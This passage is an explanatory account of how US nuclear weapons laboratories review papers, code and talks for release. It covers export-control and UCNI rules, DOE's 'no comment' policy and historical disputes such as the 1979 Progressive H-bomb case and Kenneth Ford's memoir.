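Livermore has its own faster route for some code. According to *Open Source at LLNL* (Lee 2020), the code must belong to one of several broad subject areas, carry an approved open-source licence, and have a sponsor that agreed in advance to open release. It must not be an application with commercial value or fall under an agreement with an outside partner. By August 2020, DOE's Office of Science and the NNSA programme that pays for weapons simulation were the two sponsors that had agreed, so code written with weapons money could qualify. Most of these conditions concern ownership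 and money, unlike the 1995 exemptions at Los Alamos.

### Talks, preprints, code and co-authors

The same systems handle almost everything a scientist might show to outsiders. At Sandia, the letter at the end of a SAND number identifies the type of material, such as abstracts (A), conference papers and talks (C), journal articles (J), web pages (W) and a mixed group that includes posters, videos and book chapters (P). Los Alamos sends even old photographs and films through RASSTI. One of Templeton's sample titles is "Untitled Video – J. Robert Oppenheimer drinks a martini". For a film, the author submits a description and a link, and the reviewer may ask for the file itself.

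Talks are easy to overlook because people often assemble slides late and reuse them. Sandia National Laboratories describes a case in which several presentations by one author had never had the required review and contained classified information. Derivative classifiers then checked more than 700 presentations on the department's servers, about 20,000 slides in all, and found nothing classified in those by other authors.

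Anyone can read a preprint on a public server, so it needs clearance just as a published article does. Submission to a journal presumably needs clearance too, because the editor and referees are outsiders. In practice, review therefore comes before the first submission, when the text may still change a good deal.

Under Sandia's 2007 guide, authors who made only small wording changes to a cleared text and sent it to a similar audience just had to email the administrator. They needed a new review if they made substantial technical changes or expanded an abstract into a paper. A paper may therefore need a new review if a referee asks for another experiment.

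Los Alamos handles computer code slightly differently from papers. According to an archived laboratory page, *Software Disclosure/Distribution*, the Classification Office first reviews a program and gives it an LA-CC number instead of an LA-UR number. The technology transfer division then considers whether to protect the program as intellectual property. At Livermore, the staff who issue release numbers also enter each program in DOE CODE, OSTI's software catalogue. The program receives a permanent identifier there, which Livermore compares with the one on a journal article.

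University co-authors also have to wait for these reviews. Under Sandia's guide, a report written with contractors counted as a Sandia report even if only one author was a Sandia employee, and the laboratory required the names of all outside authors. In 1995, an outside collaborator needed a memo from a manager to use a Los Alamos DUSA, and the permission ended when the collaboration did.

Even informal correspondence between co-authors can need review. Sinkula lets line managers decide how classifiers check technical emails, but makes the sender responsible for getting the check. One risk is that a colleague's reply can complete a classified association that the original message did not contain.

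### How many papers, and how long they take

None of the three laboratories appears to publish the number of papers it reviews each year, but release numbers allow a rough estimate. Los Alamos issued LA-UR-18-21417 on 23 February 2018 and LA-UR-21-31475 on 18 November 2021. If the count restarts at about 20,000 each January, which would fit both dates, the laboratory was clearing roughly 10,000 documents a year in early 2018 and 13,000 a year in 2021. Sandia's guide of September 2007 is SAND2007-5714, so Sandia had issued at least 5,700 numbers by then that year. Both counts include talks and posters, and the number of journal articles is much smaller. For Livermore, Lee gives only a running total of nearly 700 software packages available to outside users.

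Published turnaround times are even scarcer. In 1995 Los Alamos National Laboratory said its Classification Group normally took three days to process a paper outside the exempt subjects. That figure appears to leave out the time taken by the derivative classifier and line manager. There seems to be no public figure for current reviews at any of the three laboratories, or for how far ahead of a conference or journal deadline an author must submit a paper. At Los Alamos the author proposes a deadline in RASSTI, but Templeton does not mention any consequence if the reviewers miss it.

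## Export control and other limits on unclassified papers

A paper can pass classification review and still be illegal to publish. Sinkula warns classifiers that "unclassified" does not necessarily mean "uncontrolled". Several federal laws restrict unclassified technical information, mostly to keep it from foreign governments and companies, which could read it in a published paper.

Export-controlled information is unclassified technical information that may not go to foreign persons without a licence or an exemption. A derivative classifier's review does not cover it, and at Los Alamos the Export Control Team checks for it. The team also checks foreign visits, patents, shipments and software, according to *Export Control Overview* (Scarlett, 2023), a briefing for Los Alamos staff.

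If a Los Alamos physicist explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the lab, US law treats the conversation as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country, unless the colleague is a permanent US resident. *Identifying Export Controlled Information* (Anderson and Kehe, 2012), a training talk for Sandia staff, lists abstracts, conference presentations, data sets and dissertations among the places where controlled information may appear.

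### Four sets of rules

The Export Administration Regulations cover technology that has both civilian and military uses. Scarlett's examples from Los Alamos include high-performance computing, 3D printing, radiation detectors and HIV research. Whether this technology needs an export licence depends on what it is and where it is going.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover items on the US Munitions List and technical data about them. At Los Alamos, these items include high explosives, drones and military satellites. NNSA's *Best Management Practices for Releasing ITAR Technology into the Public Domain* warns laboratories that the threshold for controlled data is much lower under ITAR than under the other export rules, and that DOE might not make the final decision on releasing research it paid for.

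Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs American help to foreign nuclear programmes in areas such as reactor development and isotope separation. It can cover teaching as well as hardware. Scarlett's examples include training foreign nationals to use MCNP, a Los Alamos program that simulates how neutrons and other particles move through matter.

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) rules restrict what Americans, as well as foreigners, may read. Congress created the category in 1981, when it feared terrorist attacks on nuclear weapons facilities. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), it covers the design of facilities that make or use special nuclear material, the security of those facilities and their material, and weapon information that was once Restricted Data.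 Such information is UCNI only if its release is likely to do significant harm by significantly raising the chance of theft, sabotage or illegal weapons production. Trained Reviewing Officials use the department's written guidance to decide whether a paper contains UCNI. At Los Alamos, all of them are also derivative classifiers, so one person can check a paper for both classified information and UCNI.

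| Rules | Who decides | Maximum penalty in the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | Department of Commerce | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation |
| ITAR | Department of State | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation |
| Part 810 | DOE | 10 years in prison for a wilful violation, or life if the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
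| UCNI | DOE | A civil penalty of $100,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and possible prosecution |

Scarlett describes two violations at Los Alamos and mentions no fine for either. In 2000 the laboratory sent equipment to banned Russian organisations under a DOE programme to secure Russia's nuclear material. The violation led Los Alamos to set up its formal export compliance programme.

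The other violation occurred in 2017, when an employee included equation-of-state data in a paper on high explosives without the Department of Defense's approval. Such data describe how a material's pressure, density and temperature are related. These came from a database marked as export-controlled and belonged to branches of the military, which had not made all of them public. A reviewer who looked only at the paper's new results could have missed the problem, because the data were copied from elsewhere.

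### The exclusion for fundamental research

In the early 1980s the government used export rules and the new law on nuclear information to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. According to Physics Today, several professional societies protested, and a few started to censor themselves. Yet a study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had found that open scientific communication accounted for little of the American technology that reached the Soviet Union.

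President Reagan set the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (White House, 1985). Where national security requires control, the government is to use classification. Fundamental research is basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research, industrial development, design and production. The policy covers laboratories as well as universities.

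In principle, a result is either classified or unrestricted. Critics noticed that the directive still let agencies review research in progress for possible classification. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this a loophole. The loophole matters less at a weapons laboratory than at a university, because laboratory staff expect classification review anyway.

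Officials have had to repeat the policy. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham affirmed it in 2003. The Federation of American Scientists reported in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* that the Pentagon told its agencies in 2008 to stop imposing security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, after complaints that such restrictions had multiplied since the September 2001 attacks. A later Pentagon memo repeated the instruction in nearly identical words.

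The export regulations implement NSDD-189 unevenly. The Commerce Department's version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes research results from export controls if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Laboratory scientists need approval to publish, so they are not free in the ordinary sense, and the rule therefore makes an exception for federally funded research centres, including the weapons laboratories. Their scientists keep the exclusion when results are reviewed under the centre's own system for controlling releases.

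ITAR's definition of public information, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), recognises fundamental research only at "accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S.", so a university chemist can rely on an exclusion that a Los Alamos chemist doing the same experiment cannot. Even the university chemist may be unable to use it for work on high explosives, since NNSA reports the State Department's position that no high-explosives research counts as fundamental.

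For a laboratory paper, the rules add up to roughly this sequence:

1. The laboratory checks whether the paper contains technical data about anything on the Munitions List. If it does, the exclusion is unavailable and the paper needs government approval.
2. If it does not, the laboratory considers whether scientists ordinarily publish this kind of result. Work on designing or manufacturing a product does not qualify.
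3. The laboratory looks for any restriction on publication that the researchers accepted from a sponsor or partner.
4. It separates the results from the material that went into the research. Controlled data or software that someone supplied for the work is still controlled.
5. The paper goes through the laboratory's usual review. If it comes out with no restrictions, the authors can publish under the exclusion.

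Authors are most likely to forfeit the exclusion at the third step. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, guidance from a DOE laboratory that does open science, warns staff against signing confidentiality agreements about their research or letting a sponsor choose which results they may publish. Either would bring the research under export control. The Commerce Department does let a sponsor briefly delay a paper to protect a patent or to check that it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied.

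Government restrictions, such as a ban on foreign participants, suspend the exclusion until the researchers have satisfied them. A general reminder that the government may classify the work does not affect the exclusion. Results that lose the exclusion qualify again once the restrictions expire or the party that imposed them lifts them. Until then, a scientist who promised secrecy to an industrial partner may be unable to discuss an otherwise harmless result with a foreign student.

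### Who can approve a paper about arms

If a laboratory paper contains ITAR data, it is not clear which government office can approve it. In February 2024 someone complained to the DOE Office of Inspector General that the laboratories were publishing such data illegally. The office's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025) examined three papers from Los Alamos and one from Livermore, and did not substantiate the complaint. Livermore's reviewers had found nothing export-controlled in the Livermore paper. Los Alamos had found ITAR data in all three of its papers and sent them to the Pentagon's Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review, which approved them.

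NNSA officials told the inspectors that the Pentagon office checks for threats to national security and has no authority to interpret ITAR. They had advised the laboratories to use the State Department instead. Laboratory staff replied that the regulation lets them use the exemption. The regulation's wording seems to support them, since it accepts approval from either the responsible agency or the Pentagon office. NNSA said it could advise its contractors on the choice but not compel them. The inspectors recommended asking the State Department for an official opinion, and NNSA agreed to help prepare requests by the end of 2025.

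The dispute affects few papers. Los Alamos sent the Pentagon office 94 of its 12,263 publications in 2024, while Livermore sent 96 of 1,202 in the fiscal year. The inspectors describe the Los Alamos total as journal articles, but it is close to the laboratory's number of public releases of all kinds, judging by how it numbers them. The two laboratories are therefore probably counting different things, so the tenfold difference in the share they sent is not a reliable measure of how cautious each is.

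### An open equation and a closed program

Suppose physicists at Los Alamos write a program, here called Plover, that simulates neutrons passing through reactor shielding. Their paper gives the standard transport equation, a faster method of solving it, and results for a public test problem. A derivative classifier finds the paper unclassified.

The Export Control Team finds nothing in the paper that is on the Munitions List. Scientists routinely publish numerical methods of this kind, no sponsor has restricted the work, and the test data are already public. The equations and results can therefore appear in a journal.

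The source code may still be controlled, because the laboratory plans to license Plover to companies. Under the Commerce Department's rule, deciding to keep research results proprietary makes them subject to the export regulations if they are of a kind the regulations cover. Part 810 may also apply, since the program models reactors. Scarlett lists foreign nationals' access to source code as export-controlled. The authors need the team's approval to attach the code to the paper, send the code to a referee in France or show it to a foreign postdoctoral researcher at Los Alamos.

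A competent reader could write a similar program from the published equations, but it would take time to build and test. The restriction therefore delays anyone who wants such a program, and other scientists lose the easiest way to check the results. If the laboratory later decides to release Plover as open-source software and completes its software review, it can post the same code on GitHub for anyone to download.

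### The Los Alamos reports

In the 1990s, the laboratory's library began scanning its old technical reports for online use and had to deal with unclassified restrictions on a large scale. The laboratory had declassified many of the reports over the years. Collins (1996), in *Public Releasability of Technical Information*, explains that declassification had once been enough to make a report public. By the 1990s, each declassified report needed another review for controlled information, partly because former weapon secrets could now be UCNI.

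The library and the Classification Group spent a year working out how to treat the collection. The mass declassification review of 1971 to 1975 had proved full of problems, so reports declassified in it needed checking again, even if the public could already buy them from a government information centre. Reports marked as possibly containing UCNI stayed closed because DOE had not finished the rules that would have settled the question.

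The laboratory's own labels, such as "Limited access" and "Special distribution", caused some of the worst problems. Collins complains that nobody had documented what the labels meant, that the reports gave no reason for them, and that they had no expiry date. Authors had sometimes added one after a report was already in circulation. If an author still worked at Los Alamos, the library asked them whether the restriction was necessary. Otherwise the Classification Group had to review the report without knowing the reason for the restriction.

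After the attacks of September 2001, Los Alamos withdrew its online reports from public access. Outsiders already had copies, and the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive government secrecy, posted copies on its website. In December 2022, its list of *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy* still included an index of them. Collins's paper is also on the site.

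The laboratory defined a "publicly releasable" report as one that posed no danger in the hands of any person or organisation, foreign or domestic. Taking the reports offline set aside the findings that they were releasable, and had some of the effect of classification without classifying anything. DOE could not have reclassified the reports' former Restricted Data, because the law forbids this once the department has properly declassified it. DOE asked Congress to change that law in 2011, but Sinkula still described the prohibition in 2018.

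### From Official Use Only to Controlled Unclassified Information

In 2003 DOE introduced a general label, Official Use Only, for sensitive unclassified information that might be exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. Derivative classifiers applied it only where a classification guide required it. In other cases the author, a manager or the programme office decided whether to use it.

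Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), a category used across the federal government, has replaced Official Use Only in DOE's rules. *DOE O 471.7, Controlled Unclassified Information*, an order of February 2022, cancelled the Official Use Only directives. The order has been part of the Los Alamos contract since September 2022, according to a contract modification from the Department of Energy (2026). The inspectors who examined the ITAR complaint found that Los Alamos and Livermore had reviewed the papers under the order. Sandia has also switched to CUI. Sandia News' *Information & Security Engineering* describes the new rules as more complex and reports that the old categories "don't map neatly" onto them, so the laboratory appointed liaisons and built a tool to generate the markings.

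Practice changed more slowly than the orders. In July 2023 Scarlett was still telling Los Alamos staff that export-controlled information was a kind of Official Use Only. UCOR, the Oak Ridge clean-up contractor, scheduled its general changeover for 1 September 2026.

UCNI still exists as a special type of CUI with its own rules. The cancellation of DOE's UCNI order in August 2026 did not repeal the statute or regulation behind it.

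### Control without the safeguards of classification

Critics object that these categories let officials restrict science without the constraints that apply to classification, which include seven criteria for new Restricted Data, written guides and a way to appeal to DOE.

The objection is weakest for UCNI, which has a statutory test of harm, trained reviewers and written guidance. DOE defends the category on the grounds that Congress wanted to protect some sensitive information that could not be classified "for operational or legal reasons". One practical reason may be that people without clearances need the information. Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, tells its suppliers that they do not need a clearance for UCNI, though they must be US citizens. Without this category, DOE might classify more information.

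The Department of Energy (DOE) also narrowed the category in 2008, saying it wanted to prevent "overly-broad application". The new rule tied the definition of a protected facility to special nuclear material and to specific lists of equipment, which left out storage buildings, for example. One commenter wanted to remove the word "significant" from the test of harm, so that less serious harm would qualify. DOE refused because Congress had written that word into the law.

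Another commenter worried that a determined criminal could ask a librarian to find an old report. DOE replied that if anyone can find a report in a library, with or without help, it is in the public domain and cannot be UCNI. The final rule treats documents that people can find online with ordinary search methods the same way. By that standard, the Los Alamos reports on the Federation of American Scientists' site can no longer be UCNI.

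Export control gives authors weaker protections. Officials weigh the danger when they write the control lists, and reviewers then apply the lists without weighing a particular paper's harm against its benefits. An author can seek a ruling from the State Department, but even NNSA and its own laboratories disagree about who may grant approval, as the dispute over the Pentagon office shows. Scarlett's briefing also extends export control well beyond its purpose by treating all protected, unpublished information as export-controlled, including staff members' health records.

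The CUI rules resolve Collins's complaint about home-made labels, at least on paper, because only a law, regulation or government-wide policy can now justify a restriction. Some of those policies are very broad. Sandia National Laboratories keeps a list of "critical information" for each area of work, and staff must remove that information before publishing anything an adversary could exploit. Sandia tells employees to request an update if they notice something useful to an adversary that is not on the list. Almost any good engineering paper could contain such information, and in this instruction Sandia does not ask employees to weigh what other scientists would lose if it were withheld.

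## Secrets that are already public

An old report that anyone can find in a library cannot be UCNI, but it can still be classified. Under both Executive Order 13526 and Part 1045, leaking a secret does not declassify it. A Livermore physicist therefore risks punishment for confirming a classified fact about a weapon, even if it has appeared in newspapers and encyclopedias for decades.

Publicity matters more before DOE classifies information than afterwards. The Director must consider how widely a fact is known before classifying it as Restricted Data. Under the eCFR text, the Director does not classify new information in a subject that DOE has already declassified if that information has spread widely in the open literature. Once information is classified, a leak only obliges DOE to consider declassifying it, and only if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough.

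### What counts as a comment

Classification bulletin GEN-16, the Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), sets out the detailed rules for everyone with authorised access to classified information, including contractors' staff. It defines a "comment" as any activity that would help a person without such access find classified information, or confirm to them that it is classified or technically accurate. For example, a physicist who underlines the only accurate paragraph in a magazine article has commented on it, and a derivative classifier must then review the marked copy and protect it as classified.

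The rules are stricter for documents that carry classification markings, because a reader often cannot tell whether the government has declassified them or someone has leaked them.

| Activity | Unmarked open source | Source marked as classified, status unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it | Allowed, unless the government forbids it for a particular leak | Accidental viewing allowed, with the same exception |
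| Emailing a link | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Saving a copy | Allowed | Forbidden on an unclassified computer |
| Printing it | Allowed | Only on a printer whose memory clears itself, and the copy needs protection |

If someone only reads a marked document online, the bulletin advises against wiping the computer, since that could draw attention to the document.

Laboratory scientists may cite a well-known, unmarked source that contains some classified information, provided the vast majority of it is unclassified and the citation does not point to the classified part. For example, they can probably cite a long history of the bomb for the date of a test, but not the page where the historian correctly guessed a design. Authors have to ask their Classification Officer which citations are acceptable. They may also collect articles on a subject such as uranium centrifuges, but not only the articles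 that contain classified information, because the selection would reveal which articles contain it.

Information copied from an open source must still be reviewed. If a newspaper named the alloy in the imaginary Heron warhead, the metallurgist still could not repeat the name in a paper, because a classifier would treat it as if it came from the metallurgist's secret knowledge.

A cleared scientist giving a talk may discuss anything he or she knows to be unclassified, but a speaker who answers nine questions and says "no comment" to the tenth hints that the tenth touches on classified information. The Department of Energy therefore suggests answering every question on a given subject, such as weapon yields, with a phrase like "We do not comment on this type of information." Correcting mistakes is risky for the same reason, since an expert who denied every false claim would draw attention to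 the true ones. Sandia instructs staff not to bring up specific cases when they discuss the policy, according to training slides posted by the contractors' group EFCOG.

### Why it matters who is speaking

The policy rests on the idea that a statement reveals more when an insider makes it. In *H-bomb headaches*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) gives an example from 1950, when *Scientific American* ran a series on the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had not yet built. Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to weapons work, wrote the first article and could say what he liked. Hans Bethe, who was deeply involved in the secret research, wrote the second, and the Atomic Energy Commission had several passages removed. One made a basic point about fusion fuel that Ridenour had made in the same magazine a month earlier. Ridenour's version was an outsider's opinion, but the same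 point from Bethe might have revealed to a foreign government that Los Alamos had found no easier method.

In its first years, the Atomic Energy Commission decided not to interfere with outsiders who speculated about secret subjects. According to Wellerstein, officials sometimes appealed privately to an editor's patriotism, but they thought censorship was too crude. Telling an outsider that a guess was classified would also confirm that it was right.

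Refusing to comment protects a secret less well when the other person already knows it. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, sat on the advisory council of a German plasma physics institute in the 1970s. In 1977 a scientist there described an approach to fusion energy, said he knew it was classified in the United States, and asked whether the institute should pursue it. Kidder replied that he could not comment, but advised his hosts to study the underlying physics without prejudice. Livermore's Classification Officer, Arthur Thomas, reported the conversation to Washington. *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) introduces the collection that contains his letter. Thomas doubted the wisdom of a "passive posture" in which the laboratory waited for others to publish a concept before admitting it knew about the idea.

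A broader objection is that the rule keeps the best-informed people out of public argument. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) calls the secret of the hydrogen bomb a wall between the weapon builders and their critics: "If you didn't know it, your opinion didn't count." People who knew it could not explain in public why a critic was right or wrong. Wellerstein thinks this also hurts the government, because officials bound by secrecy cannot argue their case as fully as outsiders can and usually lose the public relations contest.

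Under the rule, insiders can still argue about arms treaties, budgets or the effects of nuclear war if they use only unclassified facts. The rule is most harmful when a dispute depends on the classified fact itself, as in 1979, when a federal court considered whether classified information was still secret.

### The *Progressive* case

*The Progressive* was a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Morland, a freelance writer and former air force pilot, for an article on government secrecy. He had taken only a few science courses at university and had no security clearance. For six months he read, toured weapons plants and museums, and questioned DOE officials. He then wrote an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, partly to show that secrecy was preventing debate about the arms race.

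*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes what followed. The four physicists worked at Argonne, a DOE laboratory near Chicago that does not design weapons, and were among the people who received the draft from the magazine in February 1979. They found serious technical errors and no measurements in it, and most of them thought publication would do no harm. One, George Stanford, worried that publishing the article might make the hydrogen bomb seem less mysterious and so encourage some country to begin research. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, also received a copy. He urged the editors not to print the article and gave it to DOE when they refused.

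The editors then sent DOE their final version and asked it to check the facts. DOE now faced the choice its no-comment policy was meant to avoid. It could keep quiet and let the article appear, or object and publicly confirm that a man without a science degree had got something right. It objected, and on 8 March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order the next day. According to Morland, Warren had not yet read the article, and said he would think for a long time before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. On 26 March Warren replaced the order with a preliminary injunction. The secretaries of state, defence and energy had sworn that publication would harm national security, but Morland says the judge found Bethe's affidavit the most persuasive.

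These public affidavits also undermined the secret. DeVolpi and his co-authors complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that officials had openly described Morland's account as essentially correct, a fact nobody could have established from public sources. DOE classified the letter in response, but the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it.

The defence found a weapons report that the government had declassified by mistake, but in June Warren refused to lift the injunction. An appeal court heard the case on 13 September. By then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who had once run a design-your-own-bomb contest, had written to another senator with his own account of the weapon, based on public material. DOE classified that letter too, and obtained an order barring the *Daily Californian* from printing it. Another newspaper, the Madison *Press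 Connection*, published it on 16 September, and the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* the next day.

Morland's article appeared unaltered in the November issue. Because the government withdrew, the appeals court never ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine can constitutionally apply to a private citizen. DeVolpi and colleagues suspected that officials were relieved to end the case with the doctrine intact, and Wellerstein also reads the withdrawal as an attempt to avoid a bad ruling.

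### The laboratory against its own staff

Livermore employees gave affidavits for both sides, and the magazine printed extracts in May 1979 under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, swore that he personally reviewed all public material on thermonuclear weapons and would have noticed if Morland's information had appeared before. Four of his staff physicists, including Kidder and Hugh DeWitt, testified for the defence.

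Batzel knew the secret, but according to one of the defence affidavits in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, people who work with classified information may find it hard to tell what others can deduce without it. Five of the defence's physicists, by contrast, could not legally read the article at the centre of the case, because the Justice Department had refused clearances to three of them before the March hearing and the other two had declined clearances on principle.

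Kidder could read the article, and his evidence looked decisive. He told the court that the article's main concept was appearing increasingly often in scientific journals, and that Livermore's Classification Officer had warned Washington about this in 1977. But he wrote his affidavit inside the laboratory as a Secret document, and it stayed in the court's closed file until September 1980. In a commentary at the end of *Born Secret*, DeWitt says that the affidavit should have destroyed the government's case before the injunction. Two government scientists wrote a rebuttal in time for the hearing, and the judge sided with them. Reporters and most other physicists could not judge who was right because they could not see Kidder's affidavit.

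An uncleared scientist's own testimony could also be treated as secret. Kosta Tsipis of MIT, who had never had access to weapons secrets, explained in an affidavit how he had deduced the same concept in 1973. The affidavit went straight into the closed file, and according to DeWitt, nobody told Tsipis that he had written something classified.

### Kidder and Bethe

Kidder thought Bethe had signed his affidavit without seeing all the evidence, and proposed that they argue the matter in private. They exchanged ten letters between April and the summer of 1979. Some were classified, and Bethe could read those only when he visited government sites, because his university, Cornell, could not handle secret mail. Morland learned of the letters from Kidder twenty years later. Kidder had the classified ones declassified in 2001, and the whole set went online in October 2002.

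Kidder sent Bethe a bundle of published articles. Bethe reviewed each one and found little in it. One article described the concept without mentioning bombs, another did the reverse, and a reader would have to be "very astute" to combine them. He added that the most creative scientists "do not usually read very much". He said that France, despite its excellent physicists, had needed ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first thermonuclear test. He feared that countries such as South Africa and Argentina, which might not find the idea themselves, would get it from Morland "on a platter".

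Kidder replied that they disagreed only about who would be reading the articles. He argued that a government that wanted a hydrogen bomb would have a competent team search the literature systematically, rather than rely on a physicist browsing magazines. The team would certainly find these articles, because some of them stood out by saying that the subject was classified in America. DOE itself assumes this kind of reader in its rules on combined facts.

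Bethe accepted that this was where they differed, and that some governments would set up such a team. But he also argued that an easy description might tempt a country that had not planned to build nuclear weapons, and that even if the principle was leaking, it was, in the words of the 1977 letter from Livermore, "a slow leak rather than a blow-out". Kidder answered the first argument by pointing out that a country would need a series of nuclear tests to get a reliable hydrogen bomb, and that the political consequences of testing would influence it far more than a magazine article of uncertain accuracy. Bethe found this "well taken" but still wanted to keep secrecy as a first line of defence for as long as feasible.

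Bethe also asked Kidder whether the government was supposed to permit the publication of any major secret for fear that objecting would attract attention. Kidder replied that it certainly was not, if the information was both major and secret. But he added that if the government lost because the information was already in print, it would have done better to let the article appear "without comment".

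In his last letter Kidder pointed out that a drawing in a published encyclopedia article was classified under DOE's own guide, and that one of the magazine articles directed its readers to a Soviet paper that set out the concept. Bethe returned the documents with an undated note in which he still disagreed about France but wrote that on these two articles "you are right". He accepted that important parts of the secret were in print, but not that it was harmless to assemble them in one article. Kidder reads the note more broadly, as an admission that the secret had been public for years. Even the narrower concession weakened the affidavit on which the judge had relied most, but the court never saw the note.

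Later events support Kidder's view, though not conclusively. More than twenty years after the case, Morland noted that the same five countries were still the only acknowledged thermonuclear powers. North Korea has since claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb, but nobody has shown that Morland's article helped it.

### What happened to the witnesses

After the government withdrew, officials looked for leakers in the laboratories. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a newspaper report from that week, says that DOE seemed more interested in finding them than in prosecuting the Madison newspaper. Other reports named Argonne and Livermore. An official claimed that Hansen's letter resembled passages in the government's secret briefs, but DeVolpi and Marsh, who by then had clearances, compared the documents and found no resemblance. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it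 would not prosecute anyone.

The Argonne physicists say that neither their employer nor DOE pressured them, and that both helped two of them get the clearances they needed to assist the defence. They had openly criticised DOE, so they had little reason to flatter it. But Argonne was not a weapons laboratory, and DeWitt's experience at Livermore seems to have been worse.

DeWitt, a theorist who studied dense plasmas, was one of the first Livermore scientists to support the magazine. In an obituary, *Hugh Edgar DeWitt*, Gould (2014) and four other physicists write that he "paid a heavy price at Livermore" for his part in this and other public disputes, including a long effort in the 1980s to alert officials to false claims about an X-ray laser weapon that Livermore was developing for missile defence. They do not explain what happened to him, and they mention no reprimand, demotion or loss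 of clearance. DeWitt stayed at the laboratory for more than 39 years, until he retired in 1996, and then kept a visiting position there. Whether Livermore formally disciplined him remains unclear, and colleagues can make a career difficult without any formal step. The obituary is a friendly account, as Marsh, one of the five who signed it, had been on the same side as DeWitt in 1979.

### Ford's memoir

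Kenneth Ford interrupted his doctorate in the early 1950s to work on the first hydrogen bomb, and he signed agreements to protect classified information and to let the government review what he wrote. He then spent his career in universities and scientific societies. He was 88 when his memoir came out in 2015 and had not worked on weapons since 1953, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hydrogen bomb physicist's book runs afoul of energy department*.

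Ford kept the first part of his agreement with DOE and sent in the manuscript in July 2014. In *Questions and answers with Kenneth Ford* (Physics Today, 2015), he said that DOE gave him a list in November of 60 passages to remove, about a tenth of the book. He answered every item. Some passages concerned events before or after he had a clearance, and others repeated what cleared scientists such as Edward Teller had already published. DOE also wanted him to delete the dimensions of the first device, although Los Alamos had given him an unclassified photograph of it with a person and a Jeep for scale. By January the two sides had nothing left to discuss, and Ford went ahead. His publisher, World Scientific, was nervous but agreed after a small change to the contract.

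The reviewers had probably followed their rules correctly. Wellerstein, who helped Ford with his sources, saw nothing in the book that struck him as still secret. But he points out that DOE's reviewers must follow guides that permit only a few bare statements about thermonuclear weapons, while independent historians have published far more. Ford's background also mattered more than the book's content, because a former weapons physicist could confirm claims that a historian could only suggest.

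The Atomic Energy Commission had applied the same reasoning to Bethe in 1950. Bethe's article appeared with the cuts and Ford's book without them, but the demands drew publicity to both. *Scientific American* got a great deal of it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* reports that news of the dispute turned Ford's memoir into something of a bestseller. The dispute also gave anyone who wanted to know which passages worried DOE a reason to read the book closely.

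### With and without a signed agreement

Morland had signed no secrecy agreement, so the government could stop him only by persuading a court to block publication in advance. American law makes that very hard. In the Pentagon Papers case, over a leaked history of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court had required the government to meet a heavy burden of proof. DOE still kept *The Progressive* from publishing the article for six months, during which the defendants spent about $250,000 on legal fees, and the threat of such a suit might deter a small publisher. But DOE could not stop Hansen and every newspaper that might print his letter, and its attempt to block Morland's article gave the article an official endorsement it would not otherwise have had.

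The government has a stronger legal position against someone who has signed a secrecy agreement. It can review the manuscript first, as it did with Ford, and ask a court to enforce the agreement. In 1972 it sued Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed one, over a book about the agency, and won a permanent injunction that survived an appeal. DOE therefore had a better legal case against Ford than it had against Morland, but it did not pursue it. Wellerstein thought at the time that prosecution was technically possible but very unlikely, because it would embarrass the department and probably reveal more information it considered sensitive. A trial would also have required officials to explain which of the 60 passages were accurate.

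DOE had no easier way to punish Ford, because he had retired. A physicist still at Livermore could face administrative penalties under GEN-16 as well as civil and criminal ones, and the laboratory could discipline an employee without having to prove anything in open court. For facts that are already public, the rule binds current staff much more tightly than retired scientists or outsiders. Even DeVolpi came to support official silence. In a postscript to the 2011 edition of *Born Secret*, he argued that the internet has so many unreliable claims about weapons that a leaked secret looks like just another until someone in authority confirms it.

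## How often reviewers get it wrong

Any error rate for classification review depends on what the auditor counts as an error. DOE wanted cuts in Kenneth Ford's memoir, for example, although Wellerstein saw nothing in the book that still seemed secret. An auditor who checked those cuts against DOE's own guides would probably have found little wrong with them.

Overclassification, which means classifying information that should be open or classifying it at too high a level, can happen in three ways:

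- A reviewer misapplies a sound guide, for example by marking a document Secret when the topic says Confidential.
- The guide is too broad, so a reviewer who follows it faithfully withholds harmless information along with the dangerous kind.
- The guide is out of date, and protects something that no longer needs protection.

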